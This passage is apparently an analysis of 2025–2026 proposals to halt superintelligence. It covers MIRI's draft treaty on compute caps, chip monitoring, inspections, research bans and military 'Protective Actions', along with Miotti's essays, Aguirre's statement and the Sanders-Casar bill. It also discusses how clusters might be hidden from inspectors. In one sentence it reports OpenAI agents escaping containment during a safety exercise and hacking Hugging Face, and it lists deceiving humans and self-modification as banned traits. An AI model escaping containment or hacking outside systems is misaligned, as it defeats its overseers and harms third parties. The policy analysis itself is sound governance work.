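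A higher cap would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. MIRI accepts this, and accepts that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters of just over 16 H100s, but gives ease of enforcement little weight. That is reasonable if 10²⁴ FLOP might be dangerous, since a higher cap could then allow the training it was meant to prevent. If the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, the low cap would spread inspectors over thousands of small sites when they should be watching a few dozen large ones.

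### What readers objected to

One reader of MIRI's explanation pointed out that the limits in existing law are much higher than MIRI's cap. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶, including fine-tuning. The reader expected politicians to object that a model at MIRI's cap isn't frontier AI under current rules. But the reader also suspected that lawmakers had chosen their numbers for political reasons, and thought their recent retreats on regulation might convince people that a stricter halt was needed. MIRI agreed that politics had shaped the existing thresholds and said it had focused on safety.

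MIRI's draft reverses Heim and Koessler's advice to give stricter rules higher thresholds, since its ban starts at a tenth of the compute level where Europe starts requiring paperwork. Whether that makes sense depends on the rule's purpose. If a threshold turns out to be too high, European regulators can lower it after something goes wrong, but MIRI believes that nobody would survive the mistake.

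Another reader asked what would happen if 10²⁰ FLOP were enough to build ASI, which they thought possible. One H100 could do that much in about 28 hours, so no government could enforce a limit there, and the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on one. This is a serious objection to every compute cap, and MIRI can answer it only in part. The research restrictions are meant to prevent anyone from finding such a method, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would fail if a different approach to AI succeeded with far less compute than current ones need.

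The remaining dispute was over the 16-chip limit, which one reader thought too low. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 chips would need 1,981 years to match the largest known training run, of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and they lack the memory for it anyway. The reader wanted such a run to take about 50 years even if methods improved tenfold, which gave a limit of 64 chips. MIRI replied that 8-bit precision would be a better assumption, which halves the time. It also said that most of the disagreement came from the reader's starting point, which was to prevent a repeat of the largest run, whereas MIRI wants to keep people from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP.

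A tenfold improvement is also a very small allowance for 50 years. If methods improved threefold each year, it would take just over two years. At that rate, on MIRI's assumptions about speed and leaving memory aside, the owner of 16 chips could match the largest run of 2025 in a little over seven years, by waiting six years for better methods and then training for about 16 months. With 64 chips it would take about six years. Quadrupling the number of unmonitored chips would therefore shorten the time needed by little more than a year, while failing to stop research into better methods would shorten it by centuries.

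## The MIRI draft: who decides, how chips are watched and how violations are met

The November version of MIRI's agreement leaves almost all decisions to the United States and China. Article III creates an Executive Council with these two countries as its first members. The Council acts only by consensus, so either country can block a new policy, an inspection or an amendment. Other countries can join the agreement, but they have no vote unless the Council later gives them a seat. The Council may also invite some of them to its debates.

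The Coalition Technical Body, which reviews training runs, works under the Council. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years and can dismiss them. The Technical Body proposes changes to the training thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. Either Council member can veto its decisions.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change any of these limits alone and at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. If someone published a method that cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold, for example, the Director-General could lower the training cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. If either government refused to confirm the change, the cap would return to 10²⁴ after 30 days, and a run at the cap could achieve what took 10²⁵ FLOP before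 the discovery. Scher and colleagues like the consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to loosen, but it also makes them hard to tighten as methods improve.

### Why MIRI gave up the world agency

In September MIRI had proposed an agency much closer to the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban. The International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would have had a conference of all the parties, with one vote each, and a smaller council to run the agency between meetings.

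| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China, with others possible later |
| Challenge inspections | Simple majority | Consensus |
| Appointing the Director-General | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Simple majority | Consensus |
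| Amending the text | No party may object | Consensus of the Council, whatever other parties think |
| Who pays | All parties | Council members |

In the September version, the ten elected countries could have ordered an inspection of an American data centre against the votes of all five permanent members. The United States and China would probably not have signed that. The November version gives both a reason to join, because nobody can outvote them. It also relies on the intelligence agencies they already have, whereas ISIA would have had to build its own inspectorate before anyone trusted its findings.

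The main drawback is that nobody can overrule the two powers. If China suspects a secret American project, the Council can't order an inspection, find a violation or call for sanctions unless the United States agrees. China would have to rely on its own spies and satellites and on the Technical Body, which must give both governments all its information unfiltered.

Other countries lose more. An amendment binds them as soon as the United States and China agree on it, whereas under the September draft any one of them could have blocked it. A French company that applied to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would also reveal its plans to Washington and Beijing. ISIA would have kept the details of such a run to itself unless it found a violation. In return, smaller countries pay nothing towards the regular budget and can keep using AI chips.

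TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island, so Taiwan probably couldn't sign the draft treaty as a party. Read literally, Article I would then forbid Taiwan from running those factories, because only parties may have them. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could make an arrangement for chips like the one it has for nuclear sites. It isn't a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

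The nuclear precedent shows that Taiwan's legal status needn't prevent inspections. But China, which has no part in the three-way nuclear agreement, would have some control over inspections under the MIRI draft because it would hold one of the two votes on the Council. Even if the Council treated Taiwan as a party, TSMC would need China's approval for new chipmaking machines, and China would receive the inspectors' reports on TSMC's factories. Taiwan would surely want protections that the draft doesn't contain.

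### What happens to a cluster of chips

Suppose a drug company keeps three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Its 24 chips exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so they count as a "covered chip cluster". The company can't avoid the rules by moving a server to another office, because the agreement forbids splitting clusters to get under the limit.

Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, the company's government has to find the chips and move them to a facility it has declared to the Technical Body. The company would still own them and could use them remotely, as with a cloud service. A large data centre could stay where it is. The government must keep the number of facilities small enough to monitor, and inspectors should be able to reach each one quickly, for instance within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

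Within the same 120 days, the government must also submit a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster and how they are connected, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. Before the company can sell a server, the Technical Body must receive 14 days' notice and approve the transfer, and inspectors can watch the move. Broken chips stay under the same rules until the Technical Body certifies that they have been destroyed, so that owners can't write off working chips and use them elsewhere.

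Inspectors then have to distinguish inference on existing models, which is legal, from large training runs, which are not. Article VII lets them use cameras, measurements of power and heat, and features built into the chips, and they may stay on site continuously. They can also limit the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips answering users' questions need to share much less. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, suggested dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 64 chips with slow links between them. This would make a large training run very inefficient but barely affect inference.

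Inspectors could also ask the operator for a record of the chips' work, rerun a small part of that work on other chips and compare the results. Scher described all these methods as early-stage research. DeepMind's 2025 results on low-bandwidth training also make slow links a weaker safeguard.

Under the draft, a facility's owner must switch off its chips if the Technical Body can't be confident about how they are used. This is a sensible default for a ban, but it could be very expensive. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure controls inside chips are probably two to five years away, so until then many owners would have to choose between hosting resident inspectors and leaving their chips idle. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Governments would insist on this, but it makes those sites the obvious place to hide a project.

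Inspectors would also track each new chip, including its memory, from manufacture until it is installed in a declared facility. If they can't track a factory's output, it would have to stop making AI chips. Scher guessed that about three factories make the main processors for all the leading AI chips, which would make this the easiest part of the system to run.

The November version also lets the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave. Parties could normally sell chips to each other. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both Council members, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for much longer. Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy chips or chipmaking machines from parties.

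### Which clusters inspectors could find

Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a cluster of 100,000 H100s and probably one of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their appendix sets out when they expect clusters of each size to be registered. The times to reach the cap assume the same chip speed and 50% utilisation that they use elsewhere.

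| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have it registered |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The largest sites are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. One H100 chip uses about as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them use as much as a town. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Scher and colleagues also suggest checking aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, in case somebody has secretly converted one into a data centre.

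These methods would not work on the drug company's 24 chips. Authorities would need sales records, informants and officers posing as buyers or sellers. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to trace because official sales records would show them in the wrong place or not at all.

The appendix also contradicts the agreement. Article V requires governments to register every covered cluster within 120 days, but the appendix's schedule allows until the second year for those with 16 to 100 chips. A government trying its best could therefore be in breach from day 121, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether the failure was deliberate. If a cluster of just under 100 H100s stayed hidden for the full two years, it could do about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the cap and more than DeepSeek used to train R1. Scher and colleagues consider giving smaller clusters a later deadline, but worry that this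 would give states more chances to hide chips.

Most of the world's AI chips are in a fairly small number of large sites, so authorities would be monitoring most of them within days. This is more reassuring about companies than about governments, which could divert a small share of their chips before the agreement begins. Scher worried that the United States and China would both do this, and that each would recruit a few top scientists to a secret project.

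### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues expect better methods to defeat a cap on compute unless governments also restrict research. At a threefold improvement each year, it would take a little over four years for a run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody would monitor, to match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would undermine the cap or make cheating easier:

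- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or drastically reduce the compute it needs
- ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites or to evade the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

The draft restricts chips partly to keep inspections effective, because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

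The Technical Body would sort this research into two classes. "Controlled" research could continue under monitoring, but nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish "Banned" research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

The September version was much wider, covering any improvement to the efficiency of frontier methods and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November version is easier for scientists to accept, but it leaves more to judgement. A technique that helps a model learn from less data could be just as useful for drug discovery as for a chatbot, so somebody would have to decide whether it materially advances AI towards superintelligence. One reader described the article as setting up a committee to decide what counts as research towards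 general AI and ban it. A member of the MIRI team admitted that they didn't yet have good answers about the details.

American law offers an incomplete precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated free speech. Scher accepts that the constitutional question is still open.

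Each government would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research and check where they worked, and could place auditors inside some companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could plausibly keep track of those, but not of the millions of people who know the basics of AI.

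Incentives might help move AI researchers into safer fields. MIRI proposes paying for the move, which would also make it more expensive for a country outside the agreement to hire them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre similarly helped its weapons scientists find peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

Scher called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points and warned that it would get harder once AI systems did most of the research. Watching 5,000 people works only if they are the ones doing the research. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so inspectors would need to know what people were using existing models for, as well as whether they were training new ones. Nobody knows how well such checks would work. Scher and colleagues published the agreement in conference proceedings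 in July 2026 and still maintained that it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, though that claim was easier to defend in November 2025.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

If a party suspects that another is hiding a site, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. Once the Council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The host and the requesting country must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

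Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its most important feature, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. An inspection under the MIRI draft needs the consent of both the United States and China, even when the site is in one of them. Each might sometimes agree to an inspection to clear its name, and the other side would learn something from a refusal. But a government that was hiding a project could refuse indefinitely. The procedure would work better against countries such as France or India, which couldn't block an inspection that the two powers wanted. Even there, 20 visits a year are not many if inspectors are looking for clusters that fit in a single room.

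The whistleblower rules are stronger. They cover employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report a violation in good faith, along with their families. Governments may not sack, prosecute or threaten them, and contracts that require them to stay silent have no force. Whistleblowers can report anonymously to the Technical Body, and other parties must offer them asylum.

Asylum matters most when the government is running the secret project, because a promise not to punish whistleblowers offers little protection if the government making it is already cheating. An engineer at a secret military laboratory would still have to get out of the country first. The drafters considered paying informants but left this out because it could look like bribing people to betray their country.

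### Sanctions, sabotage and force

A party with a complaint first asks the accused country to explain. That country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. This is fast by diplomatic standards, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the training cap in 28 hours. If the answer isn't good enough, the Council can require more monitoring, order the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of "Protective Actions".

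Article XII covers Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any party may take them if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build ASI in violation of the agreement, or is about to. It doesn't need the Council's permission, and the target doesn't have to be a party to the agreement.

Force is meant to be a last resort. A party should normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The article sets further conditions:

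- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- The attacker may not use it to take territory or resources or to overthrow a government.
- It must publicly explain what it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop.
- It must stop once the coalition confirms that the threat is over.
- Other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.
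- The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise misuse.

These limits are better than none, but two of them are weaker than they look. A country can skip sanctions in an emergency or when time is short, and people who think ASI could arrive with little warning may see almost every case that way. The review needs consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

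### Whether Article XII makes war more likely

One objection is that authorising air strikes could start the war the treaty is supposed to prevent. One reader of an essay by MIRI thought it would be very risky for the United States and China to fight each other over AGI, but much less risky for them to keep it from everyone else. Another thought it politically wild for members of an agreement to claim power over countries that hadn't joined.

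In its 2026 summary, MIRI replies that the danger would exist even without the agreement, because a government that believed a rival was about to build ASI might attack. The draft gives such a government other options: inspections, a process for settling disputes, a way to change the rules and an orderly exit. Scher and colleagues add that a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and that writing down the conditions for force makes it harder to misuse. They cite several past attacks by states on dangerous weapons programmes, including the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

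For most countries this is a good reply. A small state without many chips couldn't build ASI quickly, so its neighbours would have time to try sanctions first. MIRI expects that export controls would usually be enough, since the chips such a state already owned would wear out or become obsolete.

This reply is much weaker for the United States and China. The precedents have the same flaw as Yudkowsky's example of Osirak, because Iran and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The peaceful alternatives are also weakest between these two, since each can block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. A government is most likely to use force when it has strong suspicions and no way to check them. The September rules would have provided a way to check, at least on paper, though a great power that had lost the vote might still have refused to let inspectors in.

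The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe. A signatory that lost a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars would be under great pressure to respond, and non-signatories wouldn't have made the promise.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Hitler. It argues that deterrence won't be enough because some powerful people will believe they can win the race to ASI, so a coalition has to make winning impossible. The comparison explains why countries that distrust each other might cooperate, but the argument about deterrence concedes a lot to the critics, because if some actors can't be deterred, somebody will probably have to use the plan in Article XII. The wartime allies also had an enemy that was already attacking them, whereas MIRI hopes that governments will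 see the threat from ASI clearly enough before it arrives.

### Staying out and leaving

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. This is why the agreement is meant to bind all countries, even though two governments would run it.

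MIRI's later post on countries that stay out describes what they could do even without building ASI. They could attract researchers, host work that is illegal elsewhere, or sell cheaper AI services because they spend nothing on compliance. The coalition would offer them access to its computing clusters and help with monitoring costs if they joined, and would block their AI services and deny them chips if they didn't. The research ban would also apply to people who move abroad, so an American doing banned work in a non-party state could face arrest. These incentives should work well on most countries, since most depend on trade with both powers.

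The agreement has no end date. A party can leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, wording that comes from older arms treaties. During that year it must destroy its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. After it leaves, the remaining parties can still use force if they find evidence that it is trying to build ASI.

A small country might accept these terms. The United States would have to give up all its large AI data centres before leaving, and a president who wanted to leave to build better AI would refuse and find it simpler to expel the inspectors. The draft also doesn't suspend a Council member's vote when it gives notice of withdrawal, so a departing member could veto the arrangements for removing its own chips.

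A country that openly broke the agreement could move very fast because the agreement leaves the chips in place. If the American government took over Colossus 2, it could match the largest known training run in about ten days at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues considered having existing chips and factories destroyed instead, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI. The draft relies on inspectors to notice a break and on other governments to act.

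They also list stronger safeguards. Each side could install kill switches in the other's data centres, or several countries could jointly license all new chips, much as Aguirre suggested. Either would give a defector less time, but would also give a rival the power to shut down a large part of the economy.

One reader asked why any superpower would hand over power that it could never take back. A MIRI researcher replied that they had little confidence in the exact withdrawal terms, and that the draft assumes at least some world leaders are already very worried about ASI. Leaders with that worry wouldn't find leaving attractive. But the exit rules matter most if that assumption no longer holds because a new leader has stopped believing in the danger.

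### Ending the halt

The Council would invite all parties to review the agreement every three years, though only Council members could amend it. Miotti and Wasil proposed annual reviews. The longer gap matters less in the MIRI draft because the Technical Body could propose new thresholds at any time. The body would also test models that developers train under its supervision, to see whether small runs were becoming more capable despite the research ban.

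No article states when the halt should end. In their discussion, Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for an established consensus that alignment methods work on ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The authors think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

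Critics who prefer to keep developing AI slowly under strict supervision say the draft has no real exit plan. They want to use stronger models to speed up safety research, and one of them reported that agreements like this often broke down in war games. Supporters answered that an international body could approve larger runs once researchers had a credible case that they were safe. The draft allows this, but it leaves the standard of proof to two governments, both of which would have companies eager to resume. Scher and colleagues also think that relying on AI to solve alignment is an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be capable enough and better ones would be more dangerous.

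They don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. An appendix sketches a possible path, which they describe as hypothetical:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home.
2. They set up secure lines between officials, notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential information each year about their most powerful systems and data centres.
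3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment and the other problems that ASI would create.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The first two stages would require little of either government and would be useful even if the later ones never happened. The two governments agreed in 2024 to keep AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons, so a joint promise on cyberattacks is plausible. Once each had told the other where its data centres were, both could more easily catch omissions in later declarations. But no limit on training would apply until the fourth stage, and every year spent on the first three adds millions of chips that inspectors would eventually have to find.

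## From compute caps to bans on superintelligence in 2026

Andrea Miotti kept the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP when he reissued *Taking control* in September 2025. Nine months later, he published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), which contains no limit on training compute. He instead asks governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, by which he means AI that is vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions.

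A rule like this is a capability ban, which prohibits a system because of what it can do, however little compute went into it. Earlier drafts paired capability bans with FLOP figures, but most of the new texts in 2026 include only the ban.

### "Trust but verify"

Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home, then build an international agreement around a "trust but verify" regime. Each member would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its territory. If somebody outside the group tried, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation, much milder measures than the military strikes in MIRI's draft. He doesn't propose an agency, inspectors or a procedure for deciding whether a country has broken the ban. His 2023 treaty included a promise to negotiate the first two.

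He argues that governments could monitor the ban by watching the few companies that make advanced chips and by using satellites to find large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists recently used free satellite images to track construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

A government could use these methods for finding compute to learn that somebody owns 100,000 chips, but not whether the owner is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, which would presumably stay legal. To identify a violation, inspectors also need a rule about what the chips may be used for. A compute cap is one such rule, but Miotti's essay includes neither a cap nor an alternative.

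In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range ground-launched missiles. Each side listed its missiles and their locations, and the other side's inspectors counted them. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to inspect this way, because a data centre used to develop it would contain the same racks of chips as any other large data centre.

Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. The same problem weakens a fixed cap. The wording of a capability ban doesn't loosen as methods improve, but Miotti's method of checking it would fail at about the same time as inspections under a cap. He therefore calls for quick action, and repeated the call in TIME that September. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments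 to act instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

A short ControlAI statement for Canadian politicians asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. Liberal, Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs and several senators signed it, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The statement includes no numerical limit, enforcer or verification method. Such omissions are normal in a text meant to unite politicians who agree on little else, but a Canadian government that acted on it would have to find the terms elsewhere, for instance in *A Narrow Path*.

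Anthony Aguirre has also stopped mentioning numerical compute caps, at least in public statements. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies and their executives liable for harm, and halt recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He doesn't repeat his 2025 caps of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but he may well still want them, since the press statement is only a few paragraphs long.

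One of his demands is that countries shut companies out of their markets for failing to meet basic safety requirements. This would be easier to enforce than anything in Miotti's essay, because the EU or India could do it to an American company without a treaty or Washington's consent. But it wouldn't stop the company from training the model, and it wouldn't affect a military project.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

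The most detailed text of the year is an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September and introduced on 23 September. Sanders had referred to an incident in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. People were alarmed by what these models did, not by how much compute had gone into them, which probably helps explain why legislators began with capabilities.

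The sponsors narrowed their definition between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first wording would have banned what Miotti and Wasil called AGI, while the second is close to their definition of ASI. A court would probably still have to decide which people to compare an AI with, since an AI can beat the average adult at most written tasks and lose to specialists.

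The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. MIRI's draft defines ASI in almost the same words but relies on its training limits to apply the definition, whereas Sanders and Casar added a list of warning signs.

### Six forbidden traits

The bill lists six of these signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,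 Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

These abilities are much easier to test for than the ability to destroy humanity, but AI that people already use has them. Reason points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own account, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Read literally, it would also outlaw any chatbot that can bluff at poker, since bluffing is a way of deceiving humans.

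*A Narrow Path* would mostly restrict the use of AI to improve AI. The American bill prohibits AI that can improve AI, so a chatbot with that ability would be illegal even if its owner never used it that way. Because the bill uses the word "possess," it also covers people who have downloaded an open-weight model with that ability. Miotti and Wasil's treaty had the same problem.

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing them, though nobody has a reliable way to do that. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This matters under a capability rule because an engineer can't know before training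 what the model will be able to do.

### The pause at 10²⁵ operations

Stan reports that the bill would pause work on "advanced AI", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. PauseAI uses the same figure, as do the EU's rules on systemic risk. The pause would begin at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before release.

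This makes 10²⁵ a temporary compute cap that later becomes a licensing threshold. The arrangement is sensible because it gives officials a rule they can check while they work out how to judge capabilities. Its weakness is how the pause ends. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund staff, and a president who disliked it could fill the department quickly and issue lenient rules.

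DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so an American company could attempt something similar during the pause. The list of traits is supposed to cover strong models like these, but it can do so only after someone has trained and tested them.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, another bill in the U.S. Congress, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses compute only to decide which models the government should look at. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Counting both kinds of operation avoids some of the trouble with number formats in Miotti and Wasil's treaty. The responsible cabinet secretary could propose a new definition later.

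MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* describes a bill that would require developers to give the government essentially all information about any AI system above a compute threshold before deploying it. The Department of Energy would also assess whether AI could reach superintelligence. The bill's threshold is a hundred times the cap MIRI proposes, but MIRI welcomed the bill because disclosure would show the government what companies are building.

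### A ban at home and a treaty later

Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements, allied coordination and export controls that prevent superintelligence worldwide. The new department would work on this with the State Department, starting after American companies had stopped their own development. The published summaries don't specify what an agreement should contain, who would inspect, or what the United States should do if China refused.

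Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't address foreign ones. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, think the United States would lose its lead in about six months if it paused alone.

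Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, opposes the bill for a related reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. The sponsors could reply that they want other countries to join. Permanence is harder for them to defend, since MIRI's draft at least discusses what would justify lifting its halt.

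At the UN that week, President Donald Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. China's president, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington, and Sanders urged Trump to work with him on limits, including a ban. Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

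By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, according to Reason.

### What legislators have cited

Of the earlier texts, the open letter of March 2023, which wasn't a treaty, appears most clearly in American legislation. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill whose findings refer to the letter. According to its long title, the bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, quotes the letter's request for a pause of at least six months and its call for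 a government moratorium.

A ban on new data centres is a cruder limit on compute. It is the easiest of these rules to check, because construction sites are visible from the road. But it would not affect existing sites such as Colossus 2, and it would block data centres that are never used for training.

The sponsors of the superintelligence bill presented it as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause scaling or delay new models if its technology outpaced its safeguards, along with similar promises from Meta and OpenAI. Miotti and Wasil had attacked promises of this kind in *Taking control*. The announcement and the one-page summary don't mention the treaty drafts, even though the bill's wording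 is close to theirs in places.

A British bill would also ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, is separately working on a broader agreement. On 30 November he called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and his office plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Those subjects don't include a limit on training, so the compact is closer to the framework conventions that some researchers preferred to a treaty.

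| Text | Compute figure | Who would enforce it | How they would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's June essay | None | Member governments | Chip supply chains and satellite images |
| ControlAI's Canadian statement | None | Not named | "Trust but verify", with no method |
| Aguirre's UN statement | None | Each national government | Companies prove safety to get a licence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ operations | A new US department and the courts | Development plans, monitoring of models, approval before release |
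| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ operations | US Department of Energy | Disclosure and tests before deployment |
| Manchester Compact | None announced | None announced | Independent checks |

### Naming the danger or counting operations

Campaigners have good reasons to prefer a capability ban. It names what they fear, so a politician can explain it in one sentence. It covers dangerous models trained with little compute, or improved after training by letting them work longer on each answer. Campaigners also avoid an argument about where to set a compute cap, which has become harder to win since Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models took.

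A capability ban is harder to apply than a compute cap. If a company tells the new department that it plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an official enforcing a cap can compare that figure with the limit and answer the same day. Under a capability ban, the official has to predict whether the finished model will outperform people in most domains, or wait until it exists and test it.

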